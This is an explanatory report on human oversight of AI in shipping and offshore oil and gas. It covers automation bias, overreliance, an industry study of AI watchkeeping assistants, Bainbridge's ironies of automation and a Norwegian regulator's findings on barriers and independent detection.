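# Human oversight and overreliance on AI in safety-critical maritime and offshore work

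## How AI is used on ships and offshore installations, and what overreliance means

Ships and offshore oil and gas installations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help crews avoid collisions, estimate when machinery will fail, guide drilling and draft operational plans. In most of these uses, the software gives advice and a person decides how to act on it. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop an automated system. Shipowners, offshore operators and regulators rely on it as a safeguard, but people who work with a system that is nearly always right tend to accept its output and may not notice when it is wrong.

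### The people and the advice they receive

The master commands the ship and answers for its safety. The officer of the watch is in charge of navigation on the master's behalf, while engineers run and repair the engines, pumps and generators. On a drilling rig, the driller controls the drilling machinery and watches for signs that oil or gas is entering the well. A dynamic positioning operator supervises the computer that holds a vessel in place with thrusters instead of anchors, and takes manual control if the computer can't hold position. Shore planners arrange voyages, cargoes, port calls and repairs from an office for other people to carry out.

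Navigation software uses radar echoes, satellite positions, camera images and signals from the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. It also uses data from ECDIS, the electronic chart system that shows the ship's position and planned route and raises alarms. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) adds laser scanners, sound detectors and weather instruments to the list for more automated vessels. The software combines these inputs into one picture of the surrounding traffic. It gives the officer of the watch a list of nearby vessels ranked by risk and, in some products, proposes a change of course that complies with the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The officer then alters course, keeps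 the present course or calls the master.

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to estimate when equipment will fail, so that the crew can repair it before then. The software compares current vibration, temperature and pressure with readings that preceded past failures, and issues an alert or an estimate of the machine's remaining life. An engineer decides whether to open the machine, order a part or leave it running. Engineers once did much of this monitoring with their own senses. Morgan (2026), in *Smarter Ships*, recalls from his years as a marine engineer how juniors learned to notice a shift in a pump's vibration or the faint smell of overheating insulation, before alarms replaced the continuous engine-room watch.

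Drilling software reads pump pressure, the flow of drilling fluid into and out of the well, and the load on the drill bit. It suggests settings or warns of trouble, and the driller makes the adjustment. In dynamic positioning, by contrast, the computer reads the position, heading and wind sensors and controls the thrusters directly. The operator sets the position to hold and then mostly watches.

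In operational planning, AI works largely from documents such as contracts, weather forecasts, port paperwork and reports of earlier jobs, and it may produce a route, a draft plan or a warning about a clause. The Maritime Executive's *Ill Wind or Tailwind?* (2026) gives an example from Marcura, which sells AI software to shipowners. A Marcura executive says that a dry bulk operator avoided potential losses of more than $120,000 when the software found four critical clauses missing from a draft agreement. This is the seller's own account of a case where the software caught the problem. A problem that both the software and the planner missed would go unreported, at least until it led to a dispute.

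A planner's decision also affects people who had no part in it. In *The transformation of maritime operations*, a blog post for the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, Molloy (2025) warns that language models in shore offices are beginning to affect masters' freedom to decide for themselves. A master who receives a finished plan from the office may not know which parts a person wrote, or whether anyone checked the rest.

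### Fixed rules, learned predictions, language models and agents

How a person can check an output depends a good deal on how the system arrived at it. Much of the automation on a ship follows fixed rules that an engineer wrote down. A collision alarm is a good example. It rests on two quantities, the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the closest distance at which two vessels will pass if neither changes course or speed, and the time until then (TCPA). If **r** is the other vessel's position relative to one's own ship and **v** its relative velocity, then

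TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²  and  CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|.

If another vessel is six nautical miles ahead and one mile to the side, closing at 24 knots on a parallel track, the closest point of approach (CPA) is one mile and the time to reach it (TCPA) is 6/24 of an hour, or 15 minutes. An alarm set for anything closer than two miles will sound. The alarm can still mislead, because a sensor may give a false position or the other vessel may turn, and the calculation assumes it will hold its course. But the officer can see why the alarm sounded and can repeat the calculation from the radar.

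Machine-learned prediction has no such rule to repeat. Developers fit a statistical model to past examples, such as thousands of hours of bearing vibration or images of small boats, and the model estimates the answer for a new case. It may do this better than any rule an engineer could write. It is least reliable when the new case differs from the examples, and the person who receives the estimate often cannot tell when this happens. Zhang and colleagues write that neural networks, a common form of such models, are hard to interpret because they have many interconnected parameters, and that incomplete or skewed training data can bias their results.

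Language models produce text, so a planner can ask one to summarise a procedure or draft the steps of a lifting operation. They are examples of what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report describes their performance as "jagged" because a system may do well on a hard problem and fail on one that looks simpler. Users who get a good answer to a difficult question therefore cannot safely assume that the easy parts of a plan are right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and that an answer can be partly correct. A forty-step plan with one bad step therefore reads much like a correct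 one.

Agents go further and take actions themselves, such as sending a message, changing a booking or updating a record. Many use a language model to choose the next action. In shipping, interest in agents is so far mainly ashore. The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Uses AI Every Day*, on research by Marcura and the consultancy Thetius, says that AI is already part of maritime office work but that trusting it to act is harder. A person can check AI advice when deciding whether to follow it, but has no such chance to check an agent's action unless the company builds in an approval step or makes sure that someone can notice and reverse the action before it does harm. Olivia Northrop of ABS Consulting, a risk-management firm, told The Maritime Executive that the biggest risk with AI is treating it as self-sufficient and exempt from human review.

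### How much autonomy ships have

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, drew up four degrees of ship autonomy when it reviewed its treaties for maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. These are ships that can operate to some degree without human control on board. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* gives the degrees as follows:

- Degree one: the ship has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers on board operate it or stand ready to take control.
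- Degree two: people control the ship from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
- Degree three: people control the ship from another location, with no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

Decision support here means a system that recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person. Degree one, read literally, covers much of the world's fleet, which has caused confusion over insurance and trading documents. Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, advises a ship insurer's members that most of them should answer "Not applicable" when a form asks for a degree of autonomy. He reasons that alarms, integrated bridges and decision-support tools are already standard equipment and assist a crew that still controls the ship. IMO took the same position in its non-mandatory *International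 Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in 2026, under which "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS".

The Code also no longer applies a single label to a whole ship. Shahbakhsh (2026) explains in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* that one function may be autonomous while people ashore operate another and the crew perform a third, and that the arrangement may change during a voyage. Considering each function separately is a better starting point for questions of oversight, because the risk of overreliance can vary within a ship. For example, it is different in an engine room that runs unattended overnight than on a bridge that always has an officer present.

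Observers disagree about how much AI has reached the people on board. Steven Jones, the founder of the Seafarers Happiness Index, a survey of crew welfare, told Murga (2025) that AI was still largely absent from day-to-day work on ships. Seven months later, Morgan described it as embedded in voyage optimisation, maintenance planning and operational control. Neither counted ships. They may have different ships in mind, or mean different things by AI, since alarm systems and fixed-rule decision support are far more common than learned models. On either account, AI is currently used mostly to advise people who are on board and in control, and remotely controlled and autonomous ships remain the exception.

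### Overreliance, underreliance and the two kinds of error

Overreliance means accepting an automated output more often than its accuracy warrants, especially when it is wrong. It is a behaviour, and Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. Officers may check a system they trust out of habit, or follow one they doubt because checking takes time. Ibrahim and colleagues add that overreliance is typically unintentional, because people seldom set out to hand over their responsibility.

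One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than contrary evidence from other sources. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center on work with simulated flight tasks, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and commission.

An omission error means missing a problem because the system raised no alert. Suppose a bearing in a cooling pump wears slowly while every reading stays within its limits. No alarm sounds, so the engineer on duty does not visit the pump, and it seizes that night. Morgan thinks alarm systems are most likely to miss slow or unusual faults like this one, because the systems work within preset parameters.

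A commission error means acting on wrong advice from the system. Suppose the navigation software recommends a turn to starboard to clear a tanker but has not detected a small fishing boat on that side. The officer has seen the boat's lights, but takes the recommendation as proof that the way is clear and turns. Skitka distinguishes people who make this error because they never look for other evidence from those who find it but discount it in favour of the computer. The remedies differ, since reminding officers to look out of the window does not help those who have already seen the boat.

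Some cases fall between the two definitions. Tsipursky, in *Op-Ed*, asks what a junior officer should do when an AI watchkeeping tool labels a contact as routine but an independent observation suggests otherwise. If the officer holds course, the fault looks like an omission because nothing prompted any action, but the officer also followed the tool's output. A "safe" label can do more harm than no label, because it gives the officer a reason to stop looking.

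Underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice, also causes harm. An officer who has dismissed ten false collision alarms may dismiss the eleventh when it is real. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute underreliance to overconfidence in one's own ability, a system's past errors and outputs that nobody can interpret. All three occur at sea. A master mariner with more than twenty years of experience told Murga that he lost faith in AI tools after badly filtered data led to poor results. In an industry survey that The Maritime Executive reported, 37 percent of respondents had personally seen AI fail in their organisations. Some of that caution is presumably deserved, and it becomes underreliance only when people reject correct advice.

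Calibrated reliance means following a system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is a stricter standard than good performance, because people who accept everything an accurate system recommends may perform well while merely complying with it (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an assistant gives good advice 98 times in 100. An officer who accepts all of it makes two mistakes and contributes nothing as a safeguard. A more sceptical colleague catches both bad recommendations but rejects five good ones. The sceptic makes more mistakes, and does better only if wrongly accepting advice causes, on average, more than two and a half times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. This will often be true at sea, where following bad advice may lead to a collision and rejecting good advice may only delay the ship by a few minutes. But rejecting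 a correct warning can also lead to a collision, so no single level of suspicion suits every task.

### Why a person who only monitors knows less

To catch a system's mistakes, a person needs situation awareness. IMO defines it in the Code, in substance, as perceiving the surroundings and the condition of the relevant systems, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. People who steer a ship or run a machine by hand acquire much of this without trying, because they learn about the wind, the current or the state of the pump from the response to each action. When they stop operating by hand, they lose that information. Displays can replace part of it if they show the right things and the person reads them.

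Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. When the wind slowly rises around a vessel on dynamic positioning, the computer adds thrust, the vessel stays in place and the position display looks the same. An operator who reads only that display learns of the problem when the thrusters reach their limit and the vessel starts to drift. The operator must then work out what has happened, decide what to do and take manual control, in worse conditions than when the watch began. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

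Zhang and colleagues also found, in their review of 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated vessels, that unsafe human actions cluster in emergencies and in handovers, when control passes between the system and a person. Ordinary ships with a full crew may do better because the officer on the bridge can look outside and feel the ship move.

Over months, an engineer may lose skill as well as information. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own judgement. Either can occur without the other, but overdependence makes overreliance more likely, because an engineer who has stopped practising diagnosis has less to check the next prediction against.

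### The disagreement over the person in charge

Participants in this debate disagree about whether the person in charge is a real safeguard and what would make them one, though none propose removing crews immediately. The supporters of AI navigation in The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* believe that the officer has always been the safeguard, and that the technology helps a capable officer by providing better information. Test data in the article suggest that AI watchkeeping assistance can lower the risk of collision.

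According to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch states in its July 2025 annual report that people are not good at monitoring, find other things to do when they have too little to occupy them, and can be reluctant to use the functions that would warn them. Molloy puts much of the blame on the people who write the rules and design the systems. He thinks they expect operators to provide a crucial layer of protection but do too little to make oversight possible. Tsipursky focuses on training and wants bridge teams to treat AI alerts as practice in using their judgement.

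These positions are partly compatible. To catch a wrong recommendation, an officer needs evidence from outside the software that made it, the time and skill to weigh that evidence, and the authority to act on it. Supporters of AI advice tend to assume that a competent crew already has these things, while critics doubt that a crew can keep them through months of watches when the system is right.

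## The case that AI advice makes a responsible crew safer

The case for AI advice on the bridge starts with the limits of human lookouts. An officer crossing an ocean may spend a whole watch looking at the sea and the radar without touching the controls. *Navigating the future* (2022), an article by ABB, an engineering company that sells ship automation, warns that this monotony causes fatigue and makes officers slow to react when they reach busy waters. It adds that boredom is dangerous even in fine weather, because the crew may miss a situation that develops slowly on an almost empty sea.

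People also forget what they have seen. In a paper for ABB on the lookout's task, Kalevi Tervo and Eero Lehtovaara point out that radar and AIS equipment track vessels automatically, while a lookout has to remember each vessel seen only by eye and may lose track of some. Software keeps every detected vessel on its list at any hour of the night. Tervo and Lehtovaara call this kind of monitoring "continuous and relentless".

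Supporters of AI advice want the officer to keep making the decisions. Yarden Gross, the chief executive of Orca AI, which sells a watchkeeping assistant, told The Maritime Executive that "the human in the loop is always going to be there". Torsten Pedersen introduced Orca AI's system at the container-ship owner Seaspan and now runs ship management for CMA CGM's own fleet. He says that owners will get no benefit if they hire people who are merely content to be on board, but that able and motivated officers can use the technology to perform at their best.

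In its strongest form, the argument is that an AI assistant can only add to what a good officer already does. The officer gets a warning when the camera finds a boat that the lookout missed, and loses a few seconds checking when an alert is false. This holds as long as officers keep watch as carefully as they did before they had the system.

### How an AI watchkeeping assistant works

The assistant must first detect nearby vessels, and every sensor has gaps. AIS shows only vessels that broadcast, and its updates may be slow or missing. Radar also picks up vessels that do not broadcast, but waves and weather can obscure them, and the positions become less accurate with distance. Cameras show what a vessel looks like but do not directly measure its speed or range. In *NavEYE*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that combines all three, and they tested each step separately.

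The camera images went to a neural network that draws a box around each ship it detects. The network scored 58 percent on a standard measure of detection accuracy when trained only on general photographs, and 91 percent after further training on images of ships.

Tervo and Lehtovaara calculate that in good visibility a zoom camera would detect a boat one metre high at 3.8 kilometres, against 3.4 kilometres for a person. At that zoom, though, the camera covers only 2.3 degrees of the horizon, so it would need more than 150 views to cover the full circle. The 3.4-kilometre figure is for a person looking straight at the boat. Infrared cameras have a clearer advantage over the eye because they can detect vessels in darkness, and some can do so through fog.

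The software then has to decide which radar echo belongs to which AIS signal. Liu and colleagues compare latitude, longitude, speed and course, and divide each difference by its typical error so that the four can be combined:

D = √[(Δlat/σ₁)² + (Δlon/σ₂)² + (Δspeed/σ₃)² + (Δcourse/σ₄)²]

Each Δ is the difference between the AIS value and the radar value, and each σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The software discards any pair whose D exceeds a set limit. It then chooses the one-to-one matching with the smallest total D from the remaining pairs. In the tests, 83 percent of its matches were correct, and it found 80 percent of the true matches.

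It merges each matched pair into a single track and gives radar less weight at long range. If one source drops out, the track can jump. In a simulated loss of AIS, switching straight to radar shifted a vessel's estimated position by 210 metres. Liu and colleagues cut the jump to 23 metres by blending the radar data with a projection of the earlier track.

Finally, the software attaches each track to a box in the camera image by comparing bearing and distance. It made 97 percent of these matches correctly in open water, 80 percent in ports and anchorages, and 75 percent in narrow channels, where ships often lie on nearly the same bearing. A wrong match can put one ship's name and speed on the picture of another. Commercial products may do better or worse than this research system. But ships are harder for any system to tell apart in crowded water, where an officer also has the least time to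 check.

Once it has a track for each vessel, the software computes CPA and TCPA and combines them into a risk score. A survey, *Exploiting AIS Data for Intelligent Maritime Navigation* (2016), describes a simple version, a weighted sum of squares:

R = a × CPA² + b × TCPA²

Here a low score means high risk, since the other vessel will pass close by and soon. The weights can change the order of the list. Suppose ship A will pass at half a mile in 20 minutes and ship B at one and a half miles in 6 minutes. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, A scores 4.25 and B scores 2.61, so B ranks as the greater risk. With b = 0.001, A scores 0.65 and B about 2.29, so A does. An officer who sees only the ranking cannot tell which weights the developer chose. More elaborate scores in the survey add the other vessel's distance, bearing and relative speed, which makes them harder to check by hand.

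The last step is to alert the crew. ABB's collision-avoidance module repeats its assessment every second and looks ahead over an adjustable period, such as 30 minutes. If it predicts a sufficiently likely encounter within a shorter window, such as 15 minutes, it plans a manoeuvre that accounts for the COLREGs. Orca AI's bridge unit has eight day and night cameras, according to the trade publication Riviera. The unit warns the crew when vessels approach the limits in the company's safety management system (its documented procedures for safe operation), according to Orca AI's *Improving safety and reducing fuel costs for global shipping giant Seaspan*.

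Some products also report conflicts between sensors. Richard Farrington of Robosys Automation, a British developer, told Ship Technology that his company's Voyager 100 software alerts the crew to a possible mismatch between radar and AIS. This helps oversight more than a merged picture that hides the conflict, because it gives the officer something specific to check.

### The Orca AI and NorthStandard study

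In 2026 Orca AI and NorthStandard, a mutual insurer of shipowners, published a study of 139 ships that had sailed more than 10.8 million nautical miles in total with Orca AI's system. Marine Link's *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of AI on Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that high-severity close encounters fell by 52 percent between the first three months after installation and months 10 to 12, after an initial fall of 22 percent within six months. The fall was 36 percent in the North and Baltic Seas and 18 percent in the China Sea and Japan Sea.

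The study defined a high-severity close encounter by CPA, TCPA, traffic density, and how the vessels' courses interacted under the COLREGs. Marine Link gives no numerical thresholds, so it is unclear how close two ships had to come for an encounter to count.

The fall is large, continued through the year, and appeared on both old and new ships, as one would expect if crews were learning to use a helpful tool. But Marine Link mentions no comparison group of similar ships without the system, and without one, nobody can tell how much the number would have fallen anyway.

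The baseline is also unusual because it comes from months 1 to 3, when crews already had the system. The study therefore leaves out any immediate benefit, which could make the technology look less useful than it is. But new equipment can also distract a crew in its first weeks, in which case part of the later fall is only a return to normal. Either way, the 52 percent figure compares new users with experienced users, so it does not show how sailing with the system differs from sailing without it.

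Over a year, ships also take different routes, crews rotate, and companies tighten their procedures. The two periods fall in different seasons for any one ship, although this would even out across ships if companies installed the system throughout the year. If Orca AI's platform also supplied the counts, a software update could change the number of encounters it recorded. Masters may have kept a greater distance because they knew the office could review their encounters. That would improve safety, but the advice on the bridge would have little to do with it.

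The regional figures suggest that routes deserve particular attention. The overall fall is larger than the fall in either congested area, so encounters elsewhere must have fallen by more than half, or the ships must have spent less time in busy water. Spending less time in busy water can lower the average considerably. Suppose that ships have ten encounters per 10,000 miles in busy water and one in open water, and that the share of their sailing in busy water drops from half to a quarter. The average falls from 5.5 to 3.25, or 41 percent, even though the rate in each type of water is unchanged. Orca AI and NorthStandard may have corrected for this, and the use of traffic density in the definition may help, but Marine Link does not mention a correction.

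Marine Link also does not report who paid for the study. Orca AI has an interest in a good result. NorthStandard's interest is more mixed because, as an insurer, it gains from fewer claims and so has a reason to find out whether the product works. A stronger test would put the cameras on every ship but keep the bridge display off for the first year on a randomly chosen half.

### Close encounters, collisions and heavier use

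Researchers count close encounters because collisions are too rare to show a trend. Even the busy Dover Strait has only about 1.2 collisions a year. The usual model for turning one into the other is

f = N × P

where f is the expected number of collisions, N is the number of encounters and P is the probability that an encounter ends in a collision. A 52 percent fall in N cuts expected collisions by 52 percent only if P stays the same.

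Overreliance would raise P. Officers who follow the system's advice may have fewer encounters but be less ready for the one that the software misses. If N falls by 52 percent, P would have to rise to about 2.1 times its old value to cancel the benefit. There is no evidence that it has, but a count of encounters could not reveal such a rise. A worked example in Rawson and Brito's *A Critique of the Use of Domain Analysis for Spatial Collision Risk* uses a P of about one collision in 20,000 encounters. Their encounters are not the same as Orca AI's, but at a similar rate, 139 ships would have to sail for many years before a change in P showed up.

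Rawson and Brito also tested whether encounters and collisions occur in the same places. They divided US waters into a grid, counted encounters in AIS data from June 2018, and compared the counts with past collisions. The correlation was 0.61 for commercial ships and 0.18 for fishing vessels, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. More than ten nautical miles from the coast, it was close to zero for every type of vessel, possibly because AIS coverage is poorer there and collisions are few. The result for commercial ships gives some support to the Orca AI study, which is about such ships. But a correlation between places does not prove that a ship with fewer encounters than last year is also less likely to collide.

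The definition also matters. Rawson and Brito cite two consultancies that used encounter models to assess the same planned UK wind farm. One predicted that collision risk would rise by 50 percent, the other by 2.2 percent. Du, Goerlandt and Kujala (2020) reviewed such methods in *Review and analysis of methods for assessing maritime waterway risk* and concluded that researchers need to define these events more precisely and build better evidence that the results are valid.

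Marine Link reports that crews used Orca AI's system more in congested areas, and treats this as a shift towards more proactive behaviour. That may be right, but overreliant officers would also use the system more, and a usage log doesn't show whether officers checked each recommendation against the radar or accepted them all. To measure calibrated reliance, someone would have to establish afterwards which recommendations were right, perhaps from stored video and tracks, and compare how officers responded to the right and wrong ones.

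### How Seaspan coached its captains

Seaspan has more experience with the technology than most owners. Pedersen expanded its use there from small trials to about 100 ships. Riviera reports that close-quarters events per vessel fell by 37 percent in an analysis covering 2023 and 2024, and that the average minimum distance from other vessels rose by 35 percent. It also reports that events per 1,000 nautical miles fell from more than 80 in the first quarter of 2023 to fewer than 20 in the last. That is a fall of over 75 percent, not 37, so the two figures presumably cover different periods, ships or kinds of event. At 80 events per 1,000 nautical miles, a ship travelling at 18 knots would have one about every 42 minutes, so most of these events must have been far less serious than a near-collision.

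Seaspan also says that it saves up to $100,000 per ship per year, mainly in fuel, because its ships make fewer avoiding manoeuvres. This can be safe if officers are making smaller turns earlier, but it would be dangerous if they were delaying necessary turns. The larger average passing distance suggests that they are turning earlier, although an average can rise while the few closest passes get no wider.

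Part of the improvement seems to have come from what Seaspan did ashore. Pedersen's team studied how its ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure, where mistakes have the worst consequences, and gave captains feedback on the patterns it found. The Maritime Executive reports immediate safety improvements. The team also recognised captains who performed exceptionally well. Some risky patterns came from decisions by pilots, the local navigators who guide ships in and out of port, and the data gave Seaspan a factual basis for discussing these with them. Pedersen told Riviera that a company must still find the root cause of any incident, but that the data also let managers learn from events that did not become incidents.

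Coaching of this kind avoids much of the problem of overreliance, because the captain has already made the decision and people can examine the software's account of it without time pressure. But a captain who expects the office to count every close pass may steer to keep the count low. Giving one vessel a wide berth can be the wrong choice if it brings the ship nearer to shallow water. Seaspan's experience is therefore good evidence that the data can help a company train its captains, but weaker evidence about officers who follow live advice.

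### A digital watchkeeper for when the officer fails

ABB and Robosys go further and propose a system that can compensate for an officer who is tired, distracted or absent. MarineLink cites recent collisions and UK investigators' doubts about human monitoring as reasons to consider such "digital watchkeepers". ABB says its system allows situational understanding "even if the responsible human fails". Tervo and Lehtovaara want rules that would let crews leave the bridge unattended for limited periods on the open sea, out of sight of land and far from other vessels. The officer could rest and return more alert for the difficult part of the voyage.

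Robosys markets Voyager 100 as a "junior officer of the watch". One version only advises, according to Ship Technology, while the other connects to the autopilot and propulsion and can manoeuvre the ship. The crew can take back control at any moment. Nigel Lee of Robosys told MarineLink about simulator trials in which participants tried to distinguish the software's courses from ones people had chosen. He said the software's courses fell in the middle of the range and people chose the more extreme ones. This may help crews accept the system, but a course that resembles an average officer's is not necessarily safe, especially in situations that officers commonly misjudge.

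ABB's own research partners are more cautious. ABB's *The digital crew member comes of age* describes a three-year project in which researchers interviewed seafarers about the idea of a digital crew member. Because of the interviews, the researchers added functions to their design, including reports on the system's health and an alert when conditions near the limits of what it can handle. Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant on the project, noted that a human lookout may step in when the officer is distracted, and that a digital crew member would have to be very sophisticated to do the same. Meriam Chaal of Aalto University said that collaboration between people and technology can make safety worse as well as better.

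Whether AI advice makes a responsible crew safer depends largely on whether the officer and the system fail independently. Suppose each would miss one dangerous vessel in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same vessel only once in 10,000 cases. If the officer looks up only when an alert sounds, the pair misses every vessel the system misses, or one in 100. An officer who does this on one watch in ten raises the combined rate to about 11 in 10,000. That is about eleven times the ideal rate but still only about a ninth of the rate for the officer alone, which is probably supporters' best reply to the worry about overreliance.

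The calculation overstates the technology's benefit in real conditions, because fog and crowded channels make both the officer and the system more likely to miss a vessel. It also assumes that the officer keeps a proper lookout most of the time. Robosys's chief executive told Ship Technology that Voyager 100 lets the bridge crew "multitask safely", and ABB suggests that crews could rest while the system keeps watch. Owners who buy the system for those reasons will get less from it as a backup, because their officers will keep a lookout less often.

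## The case that human monitoring cannot be the main safeguard

Critics of human monitoring think that people are bad at watching a reliable system for rare mistakes, however conscientious they are. If officers keep a lookout less often once software does it for them, these critics doubt that a reminder of their duty from the owner is enough. They think companies should protect the ship or installation in some other way. Most still want a person in charge, but they object to relying on that person to catch the software's mistakes.

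### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this argument. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argues that engineers who automate a plant may see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role. But they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of the others. Most importantly, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

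Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Operators who have spent years watching a computer may perform like novices, and they have to take over just when the process is behaving strangely. They may not know whether a swing comes from a fault or from their own corrections.

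Operators' knowledge also fades when they only monitor, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by controlling it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Those who ran plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over within a minute has no time to do this.

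Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. This limit applies to a screen that shows the same healthy readings all night, though not to every watch, since an officer on a bridge usually has more to look at. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this kind of monitoring. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

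Bainbridge's deepest objection applies even to an operator who never gets bored. A company installs a computer because it can decide faster than a person and weigh more variables, so the operator can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task". She proposed that the computer use methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

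The argument rests on research into skill and attention rather than on accident rates. It applies most directly to systems that run by themselves until they fail. An officer who receives advice from a system still steers the ship and so keeps more of the skill. Bainbridge saw a milder version of the problem in systems that give advice, since people who follow advice get no practice in working out what to do and react more slowly than those who plan their own actions. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

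### Why better systems are harder to supervise

Forty years later, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and that AI adds new difficulties because people cannot easily see its limits. Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which regulates offshore safety, commissioned a review of the subject from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. That review, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), concludes from earlier research that the more capable and complex a system becomes, the less its users understand its limits and the less reliably they can monitor it.

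One reason is that users have fewer chances to see a better system fail. An operator who works 1,500 hours a year with a system that makes a serious mistake every 100 hours will see about 15 mistakes a year, enough to learn what they look like. If the system makes one every 10,000 hours, the operator will see one about every seven years.

The system may also become harder to understand as it improves, especially if a neural network replaces a simpler model. An update can change its behaviour after operators have learned what to expect. Markussen and colleagues add that people who use language models for harmless office work may learn to tolerate their flaws and keep doing so in work where a mistake can kill someone.

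A more reliable system can still be safer even if its operator catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 hours and its operator catches 90 percent of them, so 10 get through. A better system makes only one mistake in the same time, but its operator has a 10 percent chance of catching it, so on average 0.9 get through. The better system is still about eleven times safer. But a company that assumes its operators will go on catching 90 percent would expect only 0.1 to get through, and would underestimate the remaining risk ninefold.

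### What Havtil found in its follow-up of companies

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, report that many of the experts and leaders they met in the Norwegian petroleum industry said their systems would be safe because there would always be "humans in the loop" to notice a problem and step in. Some developers, and especially managers and decision-makers, seemed to know little about the research showing how poorly people monitor over long periods.

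Some developers had come from other industries and knew little about offshore operations or major accidents. Elisabeth Lootz says in Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* that many also have limited knowledge of how to assess risk and qualify new technology for use. Developers consulted future users to some extent, but sometimes late in the project or mainly about normal operations. They seldom involved human-factors experts and often left out the safety delegates who represent the workforce.

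Lootz and colleagues also found that companies assessed one system at a time, usually as one person working with one machine. A driller's cabin may contain several people and many systems. Assessing each system separately would miss cases where two AI tools are each easy to supervise on their own but too much for one person when both raise warnings at once.

Their evidence comes from audits since 2018, meetings with suppliers and users, conferences, and studies that Havtil commissioned. It gives the informed judgement of a regulator that can question companies and see projects that outside researchers can't. But Lootz and colleagues use words such as "many" and "most" without giving the number of companies or projects. Havtil also chooses audits partly by risk, so the projects it examines may be worse than average. And because companies have reported no AI incidents to Havtil, nobody can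 check whether the projects with weak assessments have more accidents.

Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew the industry's hazards well and wanted to test their systems properly before use. Some developers thought highly of language models that draw answers from company documents, while others strongly opposed using them in high-risk work because an invented fact or a small change of wording could distort safety information. The paper is good evidence that some companies rely on human monitoring without examining it, but it can't show how many do.

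### How independent detection differs from watching

Norwegian offshore companies have to manage the risk of major accidents with barriers, which are technical, human or organisational measures that prevent an accident or limit its harm. Companies need barriers because even a well-built system may fail. But a barrier helps only if someone or something detects the unsafe condition in time. Markussen and colleagues expect detection to be the main difficulty with AI in many cases, because software may give a wrong answer in an unfamiliar situation without raising an alarm.

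Suppose AI software controls the pressure in a gas vessel, and a faulty sensor reads too low. The software lets the pressure rise. An operator watching the control screen sees the same low reading and has no reason to act. A separate shutdown system uses its own sensor and a fixed limit, so it closes the valves when the pressure passes that limit, even if nobody is looking. When one fault affects both the software and its supervisor, engineers call it a common cause failure. For a similar reason, Markussen and colleagues do not count a manual override as independent if it runs on the same hardware as the AI.

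People can also detect problems independently, by comparing the AI's advice with the result of a tool that doesn't use AI or by working from measurements the AI did not process. This takes time and deep knowledge of the process, which Markussen and colleagues consider far more useful in most cases than knowledge of the algorithm. Even an expert may miss a small deviation, and small deviations matter most when a plant runs close to its limits.

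Engineers estimate the effect of a barrier with a risk reduction factor:

accident frequency = frequency of dangerous faults ÷ risk reduction factor

The standards cited in Norwegian guidelines limit both the fault rate a company can assume and the risk reduction it can credit to human action. If developers have not built a control function to the strict rules for safety systems, the company must assume at least one dangerous undetected fault every ten years. For a barrier that a person has to activate, the standards recommend a risk reduction factor of no more than 10, which means assuming that the person fails to prevent at least one in ten accidents. Together, these limits give at best one accident every 100 years on a single installation, or one every two years across 50 similar installations.

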